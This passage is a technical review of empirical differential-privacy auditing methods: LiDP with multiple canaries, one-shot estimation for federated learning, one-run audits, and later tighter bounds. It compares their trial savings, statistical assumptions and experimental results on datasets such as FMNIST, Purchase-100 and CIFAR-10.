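The main experiments used DP-SGD with δ = 10⁻⁵ on two datasets. Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST) has 60,000 training pictures of clothing in ten classes. Purchase-100 has shopping records in 100 classes, and Pillutla and colleagues trained on 20,000 of those records. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on the pictures, and another small network on the records. They audited only the final models, using both canary designs (poisoned examples along the singular vectors, and random gradients).

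The table gives the saving with K = 16 and second-order Wilson intervals, relative to 1,000 trials with one canary. A factor of 4, for example, means that 250 trials gave the same ε̂.

| Model | Canary | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, linear | Poisoned example | 0.68 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 4.38 |
| FMNIST, network | Poisoned example | 4.80 | 1.46 | 2.95 | 1.60 |
| Purchase-100, network | Poisoned example | 3.14 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 9.28 |
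| FMNIST, linear | Random gradient | 2.69 | 3.34 | 5.98 | 5.06 |
| FMNIST, network | Random gradient | 4.62 | 2.88 | 2.33 | 5.46 |
| Purchase-100, network | Random gradient | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4.30 | 2.84 |

The new method needed fewer trials in 11 of the 12 settings for each type of canary. Pillutla and colleagues report that it reduced the number of trials by average factors (harmonic means) of 2.3 for poisoned examples and 3.0 for random gradients, but the second-order factors they print average about 1.9 and 2.4. By those printed factors, an auditor would need on average about 530 models with poisoned examples or 410 with random gradients, instead of 1,000. The conference poster gives the figure as "~200 models instead of 1000", which matches the result for the network trained on clothing pictures at ε = 2 but is a much larger saving than the average.

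The individual factors are less reliable than the averages. They have no margins of error, and they vary irregularly as ε increases, which suggests that chance affects them considerably. Pillutla and colleagues ran audits with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 trials and drew straight lines between the results. The highest factor, 9.28, corresponds to 108 trials, and the two below 1 correspond to more than 1,400, so all three are extrapolations.

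Adding canaries had no visible effect on the models' accuracy. Test accuracy on the clothing pictures, averaged over 1,000 training runs, stayed at about 83% to 85% regardless of how many canaries the training set contained.

Pillutla and colleagues also compared their method with the one in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, which gets a narrower interval for ε from one canary by considering both error rates together. Separate intervals for the two rates form a rectangle of plausible pairs, and the usual bound on ε comes from the corner where both rates are least favourable. The Bayesian method assigns a probability to every pair of rates and adds up the probability of all pairs compatible with a given ε. In an example with 200 runs, 65 correct detections and 25 false alarms, separate intervals give a range for ε of 0.30 to 1.49, while the joint calculation gives 0.52 to 1.27.

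On the clothing pictures, 16 canaries with second-order intervals generally gave larger lower bounds than one canary with the Bayesian method. Pillutla and colleagues chose the Bayesian method's threshold with a different interval because the method takes a long time to compute, and this put it at a slight disadvantage. They suggest combining the two improvements, which have separate causes.

### Low bounds and approximate intervals

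Using fewer trials helps only if the audit can reach an informative bound, and these bounds were low. One of the more informative combinations was the network trained on shopping records and audited with random gradients. Its ε̂ was at most about 0.45 when the proved ε was 2, and at most about 1.2 when the proved ε was 16. If a faulty program had claimed ε = 2 but provided only ε = 16, this audit would have missed the fault, because 1.2 is below 2.

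Part of the gap is statistical. For the Gaussian mechanism at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio between the two detection rates approaches its limit only at a threshold so strict that about one run in 100,000 gives a false alarm. With a few thousand trials, an auditor must use a looser threshold, where the ratio is smaller. The rest depends on the strength of the canaries and of the test. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used worst-case starting parameters to measure ε values of 7.21 and 6.95, against a proved ε of 10, for image classifiers trained on only 1,000 records. Pillutla and colleagues expect their method to work with stronger canaries, but they tested it only with the two designs above.

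The reported savings also rely on Wilson intervals, whose stated confidence holds only in the limit of many models. The normal approximation is usually good with 1,000 models and detection rates of 10% to 30%, but less safe with 125 models or when false alarms are very rare. Bernstein intervals avoid this problem, but they gave lower values of ε̂ in the experiments. In the worked example with 1,000 models a side and 16 canaries, the second-order Bernstein interval gives 0.86 instead of 0.97. One canary with a Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion, gives 0.81 and would reach 0.86 with about 1,400 models. If the guarantee must hold at finite n, using 16 canaries therefore reduces the number of models needed in this example by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 4.7 under the Wilson approximation.

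The models were also small, and all were trained on CPUs alone. Random gradients overlap less in higher dimensions, so they may work better with larger models, but Pillutla and colleagues did not test this. Even with the average reduction they measured, an audit still takes several hundred training runs, which is practical for networks of this size but not for large models.

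## How the method compares with one-shot estimation and one-run audits

Two other methods from 2023 also test many random canaries but train only one model. Five of the six people who wrote the LiDP paper, all except Pillutla, worked with Vinith Suriyakumar on one-shot estimation, which gives an estimate of ε. A separate group developed the one-run audit, which gives a lower bound on ε.

### One-shot estimation

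*One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, February 2023) deals with federated learning, in which a server trains a model on data that stay on users' devices. In each round, the server sends the current model to a group of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the change, called an update. The server clips the updates, averages them and adds Gaussian noise. The privacy guarantee covers everything one user contributes, not just one example. Training can take days or weeks and uses the clients' resources, so an auditor can't repeat it hundreds of times.

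The method has five steps.

1. The auditor adds k canary clients and gives each one a random direction in the space of model parameters.
2. Whenever a canary client takes part in a round, it sends its direction as its update, scaled to the clipping length.
3. After training, the auditor calculates the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final parameters.
4. The auditor fits a Gaussian N(μ̂, σ̂²) to the k cosines, using their mean and variance.
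5. The auditor compares this Gaussian with N(0, 1/d), where d is the number of parameters, and finds the ε that separates the two at the chosen δ.

One-shot estimation does not require training a model without canaries, because the cosine between the model and a canary left out of training approximately follows N(0, 1/d), where d is the dimension. The canary's direction is random and independent of the model, so the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. At 1,000 dimensions, a strict statistical test on a million samples could not distinguish its distribution from a Gaussian. LiDP estimates this baseline by testing canaries that were left out of training.

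For a single use of the Gaussian mechanism, Andrew and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true ε as the dimension d grows. When d is large, noise with variance σ² per coordinate makes up most of the output, so the output's length is about σ√d. An inserted canary's dot product with the output is again about 1 plus noise. Dividing it by this length gives the cosine, and multiplying the cosine by √d gives approximately a Gaussian with mean 1/σ and variance 1. For an absent canary, the mean is 0 and the variance is the same. Telling these two distributions apart is exactly as hard as detecting one person's vector in the output. The proof requires the number of canaries, k, to grow more slowly than d, and the length of the summed real data to grow more slowly than √d. Otherwise the canaries or the data lengthen the output, which shrinks the cosines and makes the estimate too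 low. Extra canaries cause a similar bias in LiDP.

In simulations with a million dimensions and 1,000 canaries, one-shot estimation gave an average estimate of 2.96 for a true ε of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.15. LiDP's lower bound for the same kind of mechanism was only 0.85 at ε = 2, after 4,096 trials. One-shot estimation gets closer because it assumes a Gaussian shape, as the white-box audit by Nasr and colleagues does, and because it doesn't lower its estimate to allow for statistical error. But its estimates can be above or below the true ε, so an estimate slightly above the claimed ε does not refute the claim.

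No such theorem exists for a full training run. The result measures how well one particular attack succeeds, and Andrew and colleagues stress that it is not a formal bound on worst-case leakage. It would justify a conclusion about all attackers only if that attack were close to the best possible.

They also considered an attacker who sees every update. The auditor records the highest cosine between each canary and the model's change in any one round. The distribution of this maximum for absent canaries no longer has a known formula, so the auditor also tracks a second set of canaries that never take part.

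In their main experiment, they trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the 341,000 clients took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds. Adding 1,000 canary clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The lower bounds in the table come from applying the standard method to the same cosines as if they were independent.

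| Proved ε | Estimate, all updates | Lower bound, all updates | Estimate, final model | Lower bound, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (∞) | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

With only 1,000 canaries, the lower bound on ε can't exceed 6.24, but the estimate can. When the proved upper bound on ε is 300, the estimate is 382, so the method overestimated the leakage.

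At a proved ε of 100, the estimated ε falls from 89.4 with all updates to 1.18 with only the final model. Hiding the intermediate updates may protect users this well, or the attack may be much weaker without them. Andrew and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the attack comes close to the proved values when it has all the updates. That is some evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack is strong when it has only the final model.

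They also compared their method with CANIFE, a 2022 method by Samuel Maddock, Alexandre Sablayrolles and Pierre Stock. CANIFE designs canary examples for a particular model and dataset, audits single rounds, and extrapolates to the whole run. In a test on pictures of clothing, where the proved upper bound on ε was 34.5, CANIFE estimated 0.88 and the one-shot method estimated 6.8. A separate attack gave a lower bound of 1.82, which suggests that CANIFE's estimate was too low. The one-shot estimate was consistent with both bounds, but they are far apart.

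### One-run audits

In May 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* how to get a valid lower bound from one model. Earlier audits had taken many results from the same model and assumed that those results were independent. Steinke and colleagues replaced this assumption with a proof.

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each, to decide whether it goes into the training set.
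2. The auditor trains one model.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as how low the model's loss on it is.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the training set and that those with the lowest scores were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor compares the number of correct guesses with the most that DP allows.

For δ = 0, the limit in step 5 comes from randomized response, a survey technique in which each person gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with a fixed probability and the opposite answer otherwise. If the training algorithm satisfies (ε, 0)-DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4. This holds even for someone who knows whether all the other guesses were right. The auditor is therefore no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than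 if randomized response had produced each guess independently. An auditor who gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right can conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is above about 2.0.

For δ > 0, the proof for one-run audits has to allow for programs that occasionally reveal many canaries at once. This adds a term of up to 2mδ to the probability of getting so many guesses right by chance. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, the term can reach 10%, twice the 5% error allowed at 95% confidence. The exact term is usually much smaller, but it still weakens the bound. In LiDP, the auditor subtracts δ from the true positive rate only once, however many canaries there are.

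Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They inserted 5,000 gradient canaries, each nonzero in a different single coordinate, and used every intermediate model. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%.

Weak canaries account for only part of the gap. In an idealised example, Steinke and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each of 100,000 coin tosses. The exact ε was 4.38, but the best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. They attribute the difference to the generality of their theorem, which also has to cover contrived algorithms with strongly dependent privacy losses.

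### Why LiDP needs more than one run

Steinke and colleagues called LiDP "significantly more efficient than the naïve approach" but noted that it still requires more than one run. It needs several runs to measure how correlated the canaries' test results are. Suppose an auditor trains one model with 16 canaries and the test detects them all. Only further runs can show whether the canaries were easy to detect independently of one another or the noise in this run made all 16 easy to detect at once.

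At n = 1 and 95% confidence, the formulas give no useful lower bound on ε. The last term of the Bernstein interval alone is 2 log(40)/3 = 2.46, so the interval contains every possible rate from 0 to 1, whatever the value of K. A Wilson interval is narrower, but the lower bound on ε would still be negative, even if the test detected all the canaries in one model and raised no false alarms in another. In that case, the lower end of the interval for the true positive rate is at most 21%, and the upper end for the false positive rate is at least 79%.

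The one-run audit doesn't require the auditor to estimate how strongly the test results are correlated. It tosses an independent coin for each canary to decide whether it enters training, and the auditor's uncertainty is about those tosses. DP ensures that the model reveals little about any one toss, even to someone who knows the others. In LiDP, the auditor already knows which canaries were inserted, and the uncertainty is about test results that share the same training noise.

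| | LiDP audit | One-shot estimation | One-run audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Several hundred | One | One |
| What the auditor controls | Canary examples or gradients | Updates from canary clients | Canary examples or gradients, and a coin toss for each |
| What the auditor sees | Final model | Final model or all updates | Final model or all updates |
| Result | Lower bound, approximate with Wilson intervals | Estimate, which may be too high or too low | Valid lower bound |
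| Treatment of correlation | Interval narrows if the measured correlation is low | No confidence interval | Bound holds for any correlation and does not adapt to it |

The published bounds are hard to compare because the LiDP experiments on trained models used only the final model, while the CIFAR-10 experiments also used the intermediate ones. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the LiDP simulations. It ran DP-SGD on gradient canaries alone, with no real data, at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A single run gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.49 with 1,000 canaries and 0.62 with 8,000. LiDP needed 1,024 trials to reach 0.67 for the Gaussian mechanism at the same ε and δ. The mechanisms differ, but that matters little when the number of runs differs by a factor of about a thousand.

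### What a single run cannot detect

Keinan and colleagues also proved that one-run audits have limits that more canaries cannot remove. With the best canary and test, a standard one-canary audit approaches the true ε of any algorithm as the auditor trains more models. A one-run audit does so only if, as the auditor adds canaries, the output exposes a growing number of them almost as much as ε allows. Keinan and colleagues illustrate three ways this condition can fail, using algorithms that provide no privacy (ε = ∞).

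- One algorithm picks a person at random and publishes that person's record. The output exposes one canary, and the auditor has to guess blindly about all the others.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise nothing. In a typical run, the auditor sees nothing.
- A third publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but the auditor, who knows none of them, learns nothing about any single bit.

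The second case is the clearest reason to keep training several models. If a bug leaks data in one run out of 100 (p = 1%), the best one-run auditor is right 50.5% of the time on average, which is barely better than guessing and corresponds to an ε of 0.02. A standard audit with 10,000 models trained with the canary and 10,000 without it would find the canary in about 100 of the models trained with it and raise no false alarms, which puts ε above 3.

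The third case is an extreme form of the interference between canaries that also weakens LiDP. In DP-SGD, canaries interfere when they share a coordinate. Keinan and colleagues found that some sharing helps, as the increase from 0.49 to 0.62 shows, but too much lowers the bound. They then let the auditor use the true answers to earlier guesses when making later ones, and proved that the audit remains valid. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the bound from this adaptive audit kept rising as they added canaries, while the bound from the ordinary audit fell once there were more than five canaries per coordinate.

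*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) concludes that one run is enough to audit the Gaussian mechanism if the output has at least as many dimensions as there are canaries. If the output has too few dimensions, one run doesn't contain enough independent noise, and the auditor has to repeat it. That favours LiDP or a standard audit for small outputs, but a neural network usually has far more parameters than an auditor has canaries.

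### Tighter bounds and the assumptions behind them

Since 2023, most work on one-run audits has tried to raise the lower bound by assuming more about the algorithm. In *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) tested a claim about the whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, instead of one pair of ε and δ, so an audit can use the known shape of that trade-off for Gaussian noise.

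*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the full trade-off, and accounts for the fact that an auditor who guesses about only the highest-scoring canaries should be right more often. For the Gaussian mechanism, its bound approaches the true ε as the number of canaries grows. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with 1,000 canaries and 500 guesses, its bound was 4.56, compared with 1.10 for the method of Steinke and colleagues on the same guesses.

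The theorem behind these figures assumes that knowing which other guesses were right never makes a guess more accurate than the ideal test for a single canary. Xiang and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that reveals all the coin tosses with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. They consider such programs too contrived to occur in practice, but the method of Steinke and colleagues covers them, and an auditor looking for unknown bugs can't rule them out in advance.

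The proof also has a gap. It replaces the auditor's guesses one at a time with those of the ideal test, on the grounds that this can only reduce the number of errors. But it uses the ideal test's average error rate, and an auditor who guesses about only some canaries chooses the ones that are easiest to get right. The argument therefore works only if the auditor guesses about every canary, which the auditor in the DP-SGD experiments did not do. The formula is still exact if each canary has its own independent noise, which is roughly true of those experiments because each canary had a separate coordinate.

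Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, report the tightest of these bounds for DP-SGD. Their method resembles one-shot estimation with a margin for error. At every training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction, then adds up the results. Because each total combines many noisy terms, its distribution is close to Gaussian. The auditor fits one Gaussian to the totals for canaries that were present and another to the totals for those that were absent. The auditor then constructs a 95% confidence region for the two means and two variances and reports the smallest ε given by any values in that region.

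With 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10 and a proved ε of 8, this gave 6.65. Agrawal and colleagues then introduced three errors into the training code. Each error raised the true ε but left the claimed value at 8.

| Program | True ε | Steinke et al. method | Mahloujifar et al. method | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
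| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Only the Gaussian method gave bounds above 8 for all three errors, but its guarantee holds only if the scores behave like independent draws from two Gaussians. The three errors change the size of the signal or the noise but leave the shape Gaussian, so they favour this method. The confidence region in the main experiments comes from resampling the scores, and its stated confidence is exact only in the limit of many canaries. LiDP with Bernstein intervals requires neither assumption, but its bounds are much lower. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues compared their methods with LiDP.

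Some published bounds are also too high because auditors choose the test after seeing the results. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several thresholds on the same results and report the highest bound. In one-run audits, they do the same with the number of guesses. Steinke and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, called it a minor issue, and gave a correction in the full version of their paper. When Dorseuil and colleagues used valid methods to recalculate bounds from earlier audits, the results were 5% to 93% lower. Uncorrected bounds exceeded the proved ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. LiDP avoids this bias if the auditor fixes the threshold in advance, as it requires, and the Gaussian method has no threshold to choose.

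*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the randomized choice of training examples, so that an auditor can examine a model that already exists. That random choice makes the other audits statistically valid. Without it, the examples used in training may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to privacy, for example because they were collected earlier, and the auditor has to correct for those differences.
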